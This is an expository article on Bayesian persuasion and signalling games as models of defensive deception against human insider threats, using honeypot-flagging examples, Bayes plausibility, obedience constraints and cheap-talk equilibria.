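# Bayesian persuasion and signalling games as models of deception in security and insider-threat defence

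## Insider threats, decoys and games of hidden information

Bayesian persuasion and signalling games are mathematical models of communication between someone who knows a fact and someone who must act without knowing it. Economists developed both, and security researchers have since applied them to defensive deception, meaning the use of decoys, disguises and selective disclosure to protect a network or an organisation. In the applications that matter here the informed party is a defender, usually a security team, and the other party is an insider, who already has a password or a pass to the building. The defender knows which servers are decoys and which accesses she will check. The insider does not, and what she lets him see may change what he does. (Much of the literature makes the defender "she" and the insider "he", which keeps the pronouns apart.)

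### Insiders and their motives

*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including employees, contractors, vendors and repair staff. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation, intentionally or not. Unintentional threats include accidents, such as mistyping an email address, and negligence, where a person generally knows the policy but ignores it, for instance by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. Intentional threats are acts for personal benefit or out of grievance.

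A modeller needs a slightly different division, based on whether a message could change the person's mind. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Duplicity Games for Deception Design with an Application to Insider Threat Mitigation*, sort insiders by motive into three classes. Unintentional insiders act from habit and ignore the defender's signals. Self-interested insiders ("selfish" in the paper) break rules for fun or convenience, or out of fear or ideology, without wanting to harm their employer. Malicious insiders ("adversarial") act for espionage, money or a grudge.

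CISA and Huang and Zhu differ on how to classify an employee who knows a rule and skips it to save time. CISA counts him as negligent, and so unintentional, while Huang and Zhu count him as self-interested. Huang and Zhu's classification is better for a game, because an employee who weighs convenience against a rule can respond to a change in the odds of getting caught, unlike someone who mistypes an address. Their use of "self-interested" is narrower than the ordinary one, since an employee who sells data for his own profit counts as malicious.

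Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), compiled from the case files of many organisations, covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Insiders appeared in 12 per cent of them, down from 18 per cent a year earlier. Errors accounted for 1,750 of the breaches and deliberate misuse of privileges for 766. Even among the misuse cases, convenience was a motive in 60 per cent, money in 33 per cent, and espionage and grudges in 4 per cent each. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home.

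These counts depend on what organisations notice and disclose. Verizon attributes part of the recent decline in misuse to changes in who contributes data and how well contributors detect malicious insiders. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, add that many organisations disclose such incidents only when the law requires it. The figures are therefore weak evidence of the true rate of insider abuse, but better evidence that most rule-breakers are not spies.

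### Honeypots, audits and warnings

A honeypot is a decoy system that a defender makes look real so that she can detect and study anyone who enters it. Legitimate users have no work to do there, so in theory every visit should raise an alarm. Huang and Zhu argue that this reasoning is weaker when the visitor may be an insider. Curious or careless staff wander into decoys, and each harmless visit adds to alert fatigue, in which analysts stop attending to alarms because most of them are false. Malicious insiders can also use their knowledge of the network to "fingerprint" a decoy, or recognise it from its open ports, its protocols or its response to a faulty request.

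A defender who catches someone probing a decoy cannot infer their motive from their skill, because curious insiders can be skilled too. The UK Information Commissioner's Office analysed 215 reports of insider data breaches in the education sector from January 2022 to August 2024 and attributed 57 per cent of them to students (*Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks*, 2025). In one case, three Year 11 students used password-breaking tools from the internet to break into a school system holding the personal information of more than 1,400 pupils. They said they wanted to test their skills. Only 5 per cent of the incidents involved sophisticated techniques, however, and schools are unusual workplaces, so the percentages will not carry over to a bank.

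An audit checks, usually after the event, who opened what and whether they had reason to. Insider abuse is hard to spot as it happens because the insider is using access that the employer granted. Verizon recommends at least a simple review of activity when someone with access to the most sensitive data leaves, and such reviews have caught numerous breaches in its dataset. But reviews take analysts' time, and a defender who cannot review everything can also keep secret which accesses she will check.

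A warning is a message that reaches the insider before he acts, such as a login banner stating that security staff may review the session. It costs almost nothing to display. It cannot physically stop him, so it can affect his behaviour only through his beliefs.

All three practices face an audience that knows the organisation. Joshi and colleagues assume that an insider typically knows the measures in place and plans around them. They also warn that controls can backfire, since employees who feel distrusted or intruded upon may look for ways to bypass the official process. A defender can hope to keep only the details private. Staff may know that the company runs honeypots but not which servers they are, or that auditors sample the access logs but not whether a given session will be sampled. The games model this remaining uncertainty.

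### An employee and a server

Suppose an employee finds a server labelled as a payroll archive on his company's network. He has no work to do there, but he could open it. The *state* is whether the server is real or a honeypot, which the defender knows and he does not. His *action* is to open the server or leave it alone. A *payoff* is a number expressing how much a player values an outcome, and the employee's depends on both the state and his action. Let it be 1 if he opens a real server and satisfies his curiosity, −3 if he opens a honeypot and has to explain himself, and 0 if he leaves the server alone.

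His *prior* belief is the probability he gives to each state before he examines the server. Suppose he has heard, correctly, that 20 of the company's 100 servers of this sort are honeypots, so his prior for a honeypot is 0.2. Opening the server then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2. That is better than 0, so opening is his *best response*, the action with the highest expected payoff given his beliefs. If the probability of a honeypot is p, the expected payoff of opening is 1 − 4p. He therefore prefers not to open the server when p is above 0.25, his *belief threshold*.

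Now he sends the server a deliberately faulty request, and an odd error message comes back. Suppose that 80 per cent of honeypots respond in this way, that 10 per cent of real servers do too, and that he knows both figures. Together they make up a *message rule*, the probability of each message in each state. *Bayes' rule* gives the belief he should hold afterwards, his *posterior*. It divides the probability that the server is a honeypot and returns the error by the probability that a server of either kind returns it:

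P(honeypot | error) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

Counting servers gives the same result. Of the 20 honeypots, 16 return the error, and of the 80 real servers, 8 do, so 16 of the 24 servers that return it are honeypots. With a posterior of 0.67, opening the server is worth about −1.67, so he leaves it alone. If the error had not appeared, the server would have been one of 76, of which only 4 are honeypots. His posterior would have been about 0.05, and he would have opened the server with more confidence than at the start.

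The defender also does not know the insider's *type*, meaning his private motive and the payoffs that go with it. An employee who has a buyer for payroll data might value entry to the real server at 9, where the curious employee values it at 1. Opening is then worth 9 − 12p to him and his threshold is 0.75, so the error message that deterred the curious employee does not stop him. In Huang and Zhu's model, the defender can likewise log what a user does but cannot tell from the log whether he did it by accident, for convenience or to cause harm. She wants a data thief to enter the honeypot because she can catch him there, but an alert triggered by a curious employee is mostly wasted.

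### With and without commitment

The calculation depended on the figures of 80 and 10 per cent, and on the employee's confidence in them. In Bayesian persuasion the defender fixes the message rule before she learns the state and cannot change it afterwards. In a signalling game she chooses her message after learning the state, so the insider has to judge from her incentives how far to believe it.

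In the payroll case, if the error message keeps curious staff away, a defender who is free to choose will be tempted to have every real server return it. Then 80 real servers and 16 honeypots return the error, and the posterior probability that a server returning it is a honeypot drops to 16/96, or about 0.17. An employee who understands the temptation therefore opens the server anyway, and the error protects no real servers, compared with 8 under the fixed rule.

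Commitment can also be partial. In a laboratory design that Frechette (2017) presented, a sender chooses a message rule that the receiver sees. The sender then learns the colour of a ball and may secretly revise her choice. The message comes from the original rule with probability ρ, and otherwise from the revision. Setting ρ to 1 gives Bayesian persuasion, while setting it to 0 with unverifiable claims gives a game without commitment. A company's security team that has a written configuration policy but could quietly ignore it presumably falls between the two.

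### Where the models came from

The economics of signalling began with Michael Spence's 1973 analysis of education, in which a worker knows his own ability but an employer does not. An employer can infer ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find the degree harder to obtain. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed messages that are free to send and cannot be verified, which economists call cheap talk. How much the receiver can learn from these messages depends on how closely the sender's and receiver's interests agree.

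Persuasion theory has a separate precursor in Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s on repeated games in which only one player knows which game they are playing. Each time the informed player exploits this knowledge, he reveals some of it, and Aumann and Maschler worked out how much he should reveal. They plotted his payoff against the other player's belief and took the concave closure, which is the lowest concave curve on or above the plotted payoff.

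Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, applied the same geometry to a single exchange between a sender and a receiver. In their leading example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the just verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor can make a conviction more likely by choosing what kind of evidence to produce, even though the judge knows how he chose it. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, reviews later work and gives everyday examples, such as a school that improves its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades. Such effects can occur even when everyone is rational and knows how the information was produced. Bergemann and Morris, in *Information Design*, treat persuasion as part of a wider theory in which a designer commits to what each participant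 in a game will learn.

Security research had by then started with models in which the defender commits to where the guards will be, rather than to what she will say. These are Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds to what he has observed. The defender commits to a randomised pattern of protection, and the attacker responds to the probabilities. Systems based on these games scheduled security at Los Angeles airport and patrols in the port of Boston. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) reviews 24 articles that model defensive deception, including honeypots. It lists Stackelberg and signalling games among the most common tools, alongside games in which both sides move without seeing the other's choice.

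Game models of insiders have often assumed that the players know a great deal about each other. Joshi and colleagues criticise a 2008 model in which the defender and the insider know each other's beliefs and preferences completely, which they consider rare in practice. Their own method solves only the defender's problem and uses probabilities to represent her uncertainty about the insider. Huang and Zhu model both players and apply persuasion directly to the insider problem. Their defender chooses how often honeypots and real servers show each tell-tale feature, can lengthen or shorten the login procedure, and can misreport the share of honeypots on the network. Misreporting that share goes beyond the prosecutor's case, where sender and receiver start from the same prior.

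## How a known message rule changes beliefs and actions

The message rule in the payroll example was given. A defender who can commit to a rule chooses it herself, and the example of a small network shows how much this helps her.

A company has 100 nodes (the machines an insider can reach), and 30 of them are honeypots. The insider knows that number but not which nodes they are. He gains 1 by entering a real server, loses 1 by entering a honeypot and gets 0 by staying out. If he believes with probability p that a node is a honeypot, entering it is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is positive only when p is below his belief threshold of 0.5. The defender wants him to stay out of every node, including the honeypots, so she gets 1 for each node he leaves alone and 0 for each he enters. She might well have these preferences if the insider is an employee who is merely curious.

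If the defender sends no message, the attacker's belief that a node is a honeypot stays at 0.3, entering is worth 0.4 to him, and he enters all 100 nodes. If she labels every node truthfully, he avoids the 30 honeypots and enters the 70 real servers. If she instead puts the same warning flag on all 30 honeypots and on 30 randomly chosen real servers, half of the flagged nodes are honeypots. That is just enough to deter him, so he stays out of all 60 flagged nodes, even though he knows how and why she placed the flags.

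The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge. A guilty defendant corresponds to the honeypot, and a conviction corresponds to the attacker staying out. The judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60 per cent of all defendants.

### The model

The state ω comes from a finite set, and the defender and the insider both give it the same prior probability μ₀(ω). The defender chooses a message rule π, where π(m | ω) is the probability of message m in state ω, and the insider observes the rule. The state is then drawn at random, the rule produces a message, and the insider updates his belief and acts. The defender cannot change the insider's payoffs.

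The sender does not need to know the state. Bergemann and Morris point out that the message only has to depend on the state, as when a doctor orders a test without knowing what the patient has. On a network, a deployment script could place the flags without any analyst looking up which nodes are decoys.

After message m the insider's posterior is

μₘ(ω) = π(m | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(m | ω′) μ₀(ω′), summing over all states ω′.

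A receiver with belief μ takes the action a*(μ) that maximises his expected payoff, Σ μ(ω) u(a, ω). The defender's expected payoff at that belief is v̂(μ) = Σ μ(ω) v(a*(μ), ω), where v(a, ω) is her payoff from action a in state ω. Her expected payoff from a message rule is the average of v̂ over the beliefs its messages produce, weighted by the probability of each message. She picks the rule with the highest average.

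In the example, suppose the defender flags every honeypot and a share x of the real servers. The posterior probability that a flagged server is a honeypot is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x). This equals 0.5 when x is 3/7, which means flagging 30 of the 70 real servers.

| Nodes flagged | Posterior after a flag | Posterior without a flag | Nodes he avoids | His payoff over 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
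| None | – | 0.30 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 honeypots | 1 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 30 honeypots, 30 real | 0.50 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 30 honeypots, 35 real | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If the defender flags five nodes too many, the scheme fails because the attacker then enters flagged and unflagged nodes alike. The 60 per cent therefore depends on the defender's commitment to the rule, since without it she would be tempted, as with the error message, to flag every real server. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as she could in any other communication game with the same preferences, so 60 per cent is also the most a defender without commitment could hope for.

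Under the best rule, the insider earns 40, the same as he would with no messages. He cannot do worse on average, because he can ignore the flags. He also does no better, even though the flags carry information. Full labels would have earned him 70. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude more generally that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, they are probably not fully rational.

### Bayes plausibility

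The limit on what messages can do follows from one identity. Write P(m) for the overall probability of message m, which is the denominator of the posterior formula. Averaging the posterior for a state ω over all messages gives

Σ P(m) μₘ(ω) = Σ P(m) × π(m | ω) μ₀(ω) / P(m) = μ₀(ω) Σ π(m | ω) = μ₀(ω).

The last step holds because exactly one message is sent in each state, so the probabilities π(m | ω) sum to 1 over all messages. The average of the posterior beliefs, weighted by the probability of each message, therefore equals the prior, a property called Bayes plausibility. If some messages make the insider more worried, others must make him less worried. In the flag example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior.

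Conversely, the defender can produce any collection of posteriors that averages to the prior. For each posterior μₘ to occur with probability τₘ, she uses the rule π(m | ω) = μₘ(ω) τₘ / μ₀(ω). To get a posterior of 0.5 six times in ten and 0 otherwise, she flags honeypots with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 and real servers with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7. She can therefore first choose the beliefs she wants, as long as they average to the prior, and then work out the messages.

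Bayes plausibility also implies that no rule can make the insider avoid more than 60 per cent of nodes. Let s be the share of nodes he avoids. His posterior is at least 0.5 at those nodes and at least 0 elsewhere, so its average is at least 0.5s. The average must be 0.3, so s cannot exceed 0.6. To reach that limit, the defender needs a rule that makes the posterior exactly 0.5 where the insider stays out and exactly 0 where he enters.

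Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features are general. When an optimal rule leads the receiver to take the action the sender likes least, he is certain that this action is best for him. When the rule leaves him uncertain, he is indifferent between two actions, except in some special cases. The insider therefore enters only nodes he knows to be real, so the defender's honeypots never catch him and serve only to give him a reason to believe the flags.

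### From messages to recommendations

Most of the possible message rules are redundant, even though a message could be any text, because the defender can merge messages that lead the insider to the same action. Suppose one banner appears on 20 honeypots and 10 real servers, so the insider's posterior probability of a honeypot is 0.67, and another appears on 10 honeypots and 10 real servers, so it is 0.5. He stays out in both cases. If the defender replaces the two banners with a single one, it appears on 30 honeypots and 20 real servers, his posterior is 0.6, and he still stays out.

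The defender can combine any messages that lead the insider to the same action. If staying out is at least as good for him as entering after each message separately, it is at least as good on average, so it is still a best response when he learns only that one of them appeared. The defender therefore never needs more messages than the insider has actions, and each message can recommend an action. This argument is a form of the revelation principle in economics.

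A recommendation is useless unless he wants to follow it. The obedience constraints say that he does. For every action a that the rule recommends and every alternative b,

Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0, summing over the states.

Dividing the sum by the probability of the recommendation would give the difference between two expected payoffs at his posterior. Without that division, the sum is linear in the probabilities π, as is the defender's expected payoff, Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) v(a, ω), summed over states and actions. She therefore maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly unless it is very large.

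For the network, let h be the share of honeypots at which she recommends staying out and r the share of real servers. She solves:

- maximise 0.3h + 0.7r
- subject to 0.3h − 0.7r ≥ 0 (he obeys "stay out")
- and 0.7(1 − r) − 0.3(1 − h) ≥ 0 (he obeys "enter")
- with h and r between 0 and 1.

The constraint for "enter" simplifies to 0.7r − 0.3h ≤ 0.4. Any rule that satisfies the constraint for "stay out", 0.7r ≤ 0.3h, also satisfies this one, because it makes the left side at most 0. Only the "stay out" constraint binds, since the insider needs no persuading to enter. It limits the objective to at most 0.6h, and the defender reaches the maximum of 0.6 with h = 1 and r = 3/7.

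On a chart of h against r, the rules he would obey form a triangle. Its corners are silence (0, 0), full disclosure (1, 0) and the best rule (1, 3/7). Bergemann and Morris find the same shape for a government that wants a firm to invest in both good and bad times, with no, complete and partial information at the corners.

The reduction to recommendations assumes that the receiver always chooses an exact best response. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) lets the receiver take any action that is not much worse than his best one. In the paper's example, which has only two actions and three states, every rule whose messages each recommend a single action gives the sender at most half of what she could get. A defender who doubts that her staff weigh the odds precisely may therefore benefit from using more messages than there are actions.

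### Breaking ties

At a flagged node the insider's posterior is exactly 0.5, so he is indifferent between entering and staying out. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Without this convention the defender would have no best rule, because any rule could be improved on. If she flags 29 real servers instead of 30, the posterior is 30/59, or about 0.51, and he strictly prefers to stay out of the 59 flagged nodes. On a larger network she could bring the share of nodes he stays out of as close to 60 per cent as she liked, but could not reach it.

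*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a Russian school of control theory that calls this generous convention the benevolence hypothesis. The school also uses a stricter criterion, judging a design by whichever of the other side's optimal responses is worst for the designer.

In the example, the two criteria differ by a vanishing amount, but only if the defender has the insider's payoffs exactly right. Suppose the insider loses 0.9 instead of 1 by entering a honeypot. His threshold rises to about 0.53, and he enters all 60 flagged nodes, leaving the defender worse off than with honest labels. If she flagged only 25 real servers, she would protect five fewer nodes but deter anyone with a threshold up to 30/55, or about 0.55. A sensible defender would presumably accept that reduction in exchange for the safety margin.

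### The concave closure

A graph of the defender's payoff v̂(p) against the insider's belief p leads to the same answer. The graph is a single step, with height 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and height 1 for beliefs from 0.5 to 1. At the prior of 0.3 the height is 0, which is the defender's payoff from silence.

A rule with two messages gives two points on this graph, one for each posterior. Because the posteriors average to the prior, the defender's expected payoff lies on the straight line between the two points, directly above the prior. Her best line is the one that is highest at the prior of 0.3. It runs from (0, 0) to the top of the step at (0.5, 1), so her expected payoff is 0.6. The prior lies three-fifths of the way from 0 to 0.5, so three-fifths of the messages must be flags.

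Repeating this for every prior traces out the concave closure of v̂, which here is V(p) = 2p for beliefs up to 0.5 and V(p) = 1 beyond. The best payoff from persuasion is V(μ₀), and the gain over silence is V(μ₀) − v̂(μ₀). The slope is 2 because, as long as fewer than half the nodes are honeypots, converting one more real server into a decoy keeps the insider out of two more nodes: the decoy itself and another real server that the defender can now flag without losing credibility.

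The picture is usable for two states and barely for three. Sayin and Başar (2019), in *Persuasion-based Robust Sensor Design Against Attackers with Unknown Control Objectives*, consider the geometric method practical only when the state space is very small. Their own problem is far outside that range. An attacker has tapped the sensor readings of an industrial control system, and the defender encodes the readings to minimise the damage the attacker does. They assume that the quantities are normally distributed and that the messages are linear functions of the readings plus noise, which turns the defender's task into another standard type of optimisation problem.

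### When persuasion gains nothing

If honeypots made up half of the network or more, the insider would stay out of everything even without a message, and messages could not improve on that. On the graph, v̂ and its concave closure are equal at any prior of 0.5 or more. If v̂ is concave, they are equal at every prior, and sending no message is always optimal.

The defender can do no better than silence when her interests and the insider's are opposed. Suppose she now gains 1 when he enters a honeypot, because she can catch him, and loses 1 when he enters a real server. If p is his belief that a node is a honeypot, her payoff is 2p − 1 when p is below 0.5, because he enters, and 0 when p is above 0.5, because he stays out. That graph rises in a straight line from −1 to 0 and then levels off. No line between two of its points passes above it, so no message rule can raise her average payoff.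 At the prior of 0.3, she loses 0.4 per node on average if she stays silent. She would lose 0.7 if she labelled every node truthfully, because he would enter only the real servers. Sayin and Başar note that a defender whose aims are exactly opposed to the attacker's tells him nothing useful, because a better-informed attacker never does less damage.

If the person at the keyboard is a colleague who needs the real servers, and the defender's payoffs are the same as his, v̂ is convex instead: it falls from 1 to 0 and then stays flat. Full labels are therefore optimal, and they raise her payoff from 0.4 to 0.7 per node. The defender who wants the insider out of every node falls between these two cases. She and the insider both want him to avoid the honeypots but disagree about the real servers, and the partial flag uses that agreement to keep him out of some of the real servers.

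Kamenica and Gentzkow give a test that does not need a graph. The sender can gain only if there is some information she would share, meaning something she could learn that would make her want the receiver to know it too. If such information exists and the receiver prefers his default action by a clear margin at the prior, she always gains. In the flag example, the defender would gladly tell the insider that a node is a honeypot, and the insider's margin for entering at the prior is 0.4, so she gains. A defender who wants to catch the insider has nothing to share, because telling him about a honeypot would scare him off and telling him about a real server would only encourage him.

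In another of their examples, a politician wants a policy to match the state, while a lobbyist wants it to match a weighted average of the state and a fixed, extreme target. The lobbyist does best to commission a fully revealing study if the state has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half. How extreme the target is doesn't affect this choice, because it lowers his payoff whatever the study finds.

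### How hard the best rule is to compute

The defender's linear programme is tiny for a single node, but it grows when the insider chooses among nodes. Suppose he will open one of 20 servers, and each server can be one of three kinds. A state specifies the kind of every server, so there are 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion. The programme needs a variable for every pair of state and action.

Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, asked when a defender in this position, or any sender facing a receiver with many actions, can find the best rule without writing out the whole programme. One of their examples shows why finding it may be worthwhile. A financial adviser recommends one of two stocks to an investor who cares only about short-term returns. Each stock is equally likely to have a low, moderate or high short-term return (0, slightly more than 1, or 2), independently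 of the other. The adviser cares about long-term performance, and only moderate stocks do well in the long run. With full information or none, the investor chooses a moderate stock a third of the time. The adviser can raise this to five-ninths by recommending the moderate stock when there is exactly one and tossing a coin otherwise. The investor follows the recommendation because, when exactly one stock is moderate, the other is worth 1 to him on average, slightly less than the one recommended.

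In general, the difficulty of finding such rules depends on the prior. Payoffs from all the actions might be independent draws from the same distribution, for example when servers are built from one template. For this case, Dughmi and Xu give an algorithm that finds the best rule in polynomial time, so its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. If the payoffs are also never negative, even a crude rule that sends a separate "high" or "low" signal about each action achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best payoff.

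If the draws are independent but the distributions differ, computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle, a type of problem for which computer scientists expect no fast method. A real network, with its mail servers, payroll archives and test machines, looks more like this case. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether a defender could still generate good messages one at a time without computing the whole rule's expected payoff.

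A sender who can only sample from an arbitrary prior can solve a linear programme on the sample. The resulting rule comes within a small amount ε of the sender's best payoff, but the receiver might gain up to ε by disobeying it. Some sacrifice of this kind is provably unavoidable for any fast method that relies on samples alone. An insider who ignores tiny advantages will still obey, but one who acts on them may disobey a rule designed to make him only just willing to comply.

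A defender may also have fewer messages than the insider has actions, for example when a login banner can show only two or three texts. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) gives a polynomial-time method for this case if the actions are symmetric.

Another obstacle is organisational: the model lets every message depend on the whole state, but a large company may have no single system with access to all of it. In *Persuasion by Parts*, Jia, Wang and Xu (2026) calculate how much this limits persuasion when the receiver's payoff from acting is a sum of independent parts and a different source reports on each. Their simplest case has two parts, each worth 1 or −2 with equal probability, and the receiver acts if the expected sum is at least 0. A designer who sees both parts can send the same message unless both are worth −2. The expected sum given that message is 0, so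 the receiver acts 75 per cent of the time. When each source has information only on its own part, the designer can get the receiver to act at most 60 per cent of the time.

Jia and colleagues prove that the loss has a limit. If joint messages would succeed with probability q, separate ones succeed with probability at least a fixed fraction of q², however many sources there are. In bad cases the loss reaches that limit, so a success rate of 10 per cent drops to about 1 per cent. A company would face a similar problem if one team ran the decoys, another picked the sessions to audit, and neither could see the other's list.

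### Several insiders and private knowledge

With several insiders, the defender's rule recommends an action to each of them at once. Write σ(a | ω) for the probability of a whole list of recommendations a in state ω, aᵢ for the entry addressed to insider i, and a₋ᵢ for all the others. Obedience now requires, for every insider i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative b,

Σ μ₀(ω) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | ω) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ 0, summing over the states and over a₋ᵢ.

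Each insider's payoff may depend on what his colleagues do, and he can infer something about their recommendations from his own. In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) call a rule that meets all these constraints a Bayes correlated equilibrium. They show that such rules describe exactly the outcomes that can arise when people may receive extra information about the state. The constraints are linear, so the defender still faces a linear programme.

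The definition also allows for information the insiders have found out by themselves, which further constrains the defender. Suppose the single insider on the 100-node network has a fingerprinting test that identifies honeypots and real servers correctly with the same probability q. Suppose also that the defender can tailor her flags to his test results, which is the best case for her. If the test is less than 70 per cent accurate, it makes no difference, because he would enter every node whatever it showed, and she can still keep him out of 60 per cent of them. Above that level, the share she can keep him out of is 1.3 − q. It falls to 40 per cent if the test is right nine times in ten, and to 30 per cent, the same as under full disclosure, if the test is perfect. Bergemann and Morris find the same pattern in their investment example, where private information reduces the government's options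 only when it is strong.

Private messages can protect more nodes than public ones when there are several insiders. Suppose there are two, each with the original payoffs and no test, and the attack the defender fears needs both of them, so she only has to keep one out of each node. A public flag still protects 60 nodes. With private flags, she can warn both insiders about the 30 honeypots, only the first about 30 real servers, and only the second about another 30, leaving 10 unflagged. Each insider sees 60 flags, half of them on honeypots, and stays out of the flagged nodes. This protects 90 nodes, because at least one insider stays out of each.

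This fails as soon as they compare what they have seen. A node that only one of them has seen flagged must be real, so together they can identify every honeypot, and the defender is left with 30. Zabarnyi (2026), in *Designing Information in a Forest*, studies the intermediate case in which some people see the messages sent to others, as supervisors may see what their staff receive. In his example, a supplier needs at least two of three managers to buy a product. With private messages, the supplier can always persuade two. If one manager can read what the other two receive, he can succeed at most five times in six. If one of those two can also read the other's messages, the maximum falls to three in four.

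Such leaks also affect how hard it is to compute the best rule. Zabarnyi gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the sender cares only about how many people comply and each person's messages travel up a single line of superiors. When messages can reach several unrelated superiors, as they would in a company where staff report to both a line manager and a project lead, even finding a close approximation is NP-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely.

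If the insiders' choices affect each other, the defender has another reason to care who receives which message. Suppose each insider finds staying out more attractive when his colleague also stays out, perhaps because nobody likes to be the only one following the rules. Bergemann and Morris show that a public message then works better, because an insider who receives it knows that the other has too, which loosens both obedience constraints. Private messages work better when each insider finds staying out less attractive if his colleague stays out.

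When insiders influence one another, the problem of ties returns in a more serious form. The obedience constraints guarantee that each insider will follow his recommendation if he expects the others to follow theirs, but there may also be a second equilibrium in which all of them ignore the flags because they expect the others to. *On Information Design in Games*, by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, extends the concave closure to several receivers by including their beliefs about one another's beliefs as well as about the state. The method also works when the designer assumes that the receivers will choose the equilibrium she likes least, which is the safer assumption for a defender whose staff may be inclined to ignore her.

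## Signalling games in which the defender is not bound by a rule

The flags on the 100-node network kept the insider out of 60 nodes only because the defender could not flag more than 30 real servers. A signalling game models a defender who can flag as many real servers as she likes.

Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, set out the order of play. Chance draws the state, which papers on signalling usually call the sender's "type", from a known distribution. The sender sees the state and picks a message. The receiver sees only the message, forms a belief about the state and picks an action. Both then collect their payoffs. Sending a flag does not itself lower the sender's payoff, and the insider cannot verify the flags, so the game on the 100-node network is cheap talk.

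### Equilibrium without commitment

A message rule π(m | ω) still describes what the defender does, but nothing enforces it. The insider has to work out which rule she would want to follow, and that depends on how he will react. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of a message rule, a response by the insider and a set of posterior beliefs μₘ that meet three conditions:

- In every state ω, the defender sends only messages that give her the highest expected payoff in that state, given his response.
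- After every message m, the insider takes an action that maximises Σ μₘ(ω) u(a, ω), his expected payoff at his posterior.
- If the defender sends m with positive probability, μₘ follows from the prior and π by Bayes' rule. For a message she never sends, the definition allows any belief.

A defender who can commit to a rule does not have to send the message she prefers at each server. Flagging 30 of the 70 real servers is best for her on average, but she would still prefer to flag any one of the other 40.

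Equilibria differ in how much the insider learns about the state. In a *separating* equilibrium the defender sends different messages in different states, so the insider learns the state. In a *pooling* equilibrium she sends each message with the same probability in every state, so he learns nothing. In a *partly revealing* equilibrium, also called partially separating or hybrid, the probabilities differ between states, but the message does not always tell him which state he is in.

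On the 100-node network, a separating equilibrium in which the defender flags only the 30 honeypots cannot hold. The insider would avoid flagged nodes and enter the rest, so she would start flagging real servers too. A pooling equilibrium does hold. She flags all 100 nodes, so the flag carries no information and his posterior probability that a node is a honeypot stays at 0.3. He enters every node, for an expected payoff of 0.4 each.

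This equilibrium also depends on what the attacker would believe about a node without a flag. Bayes' rule does not determine that belief, because every node is flagged in equilibrium. If he were sure that an unflagged node was a honeypot, he would stay out, and the defender would start removing flags. The equilibrium therefore holds only if he puts the chance that an unflagged node is a honeypot at 0.5 or less.

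No other equilibrium is better for the defender. Her payoff depends only on whether the attacker stays out, so at every node she sends whichever message is most likely to deter him, and all the messages she uses must deter him equally well. His posteriors average 0.3, so at least one is 0.3 or lower, and after that message he is certain to enter. He must then enter after all the others as well. Her labels might move his belief to 0.4 at some nodes and 0.2 at others, but he enters every node regardless.

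Without commitment, the defender protects no nodes, compared with 60 under the best rule and 30 under honest labels. The insider gets 40 with or without her commitment, so only she is worse off without it. She would gain from any way of committing herself that he could verify.

### Costly lies and shared interests

The flags regain some influence on the insider if a false one lowers the defender's payoff more than a true one. Suppose the flag is a configuration that slows a real server down for its users, which lowers her payoff by c, but has no effect on her payoff when used on a honeypot. If c is 1 or more, she has no reason to flag a real server, because she cannot gain more than 1 by doing so. Honest labels are then an equilibrium, and the insider avoids 30 nodes.

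If c is between 0 and 1, there is a partly revealing equilibrium with the same 60 flags as under commitment, half of them on honeypots. The insider is indifferent between entering a flagged node and staying out, and he stays out with probability c. The expected gain from a false flag then equals its cost, so the defender is willing to flag some real servers and not others. If c is 0.5, the insider avoids 30 of the 60 flagged nodes on average. The defender gains 30 from this, and the false flags cost her 15, so her net gain is 15. If c is 0.9, her net gain is 27. She does better when false flags cost more, because the cost makes the flags believable.

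Navin Kartik developed a general model of lying costs in 2009. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, say that it links two older models. It is cheap talk when the cost of lying is zero, and a game of verifiable disclosure, in which the sender may stay silent but cannot lie, when the cost is infinite. A defender who had unfakeable proof that a node was a honeypot would show it at all 30 honeypots. The insider would conclude that the other 70 nodes were real, so the result would be the same as with honest labels.

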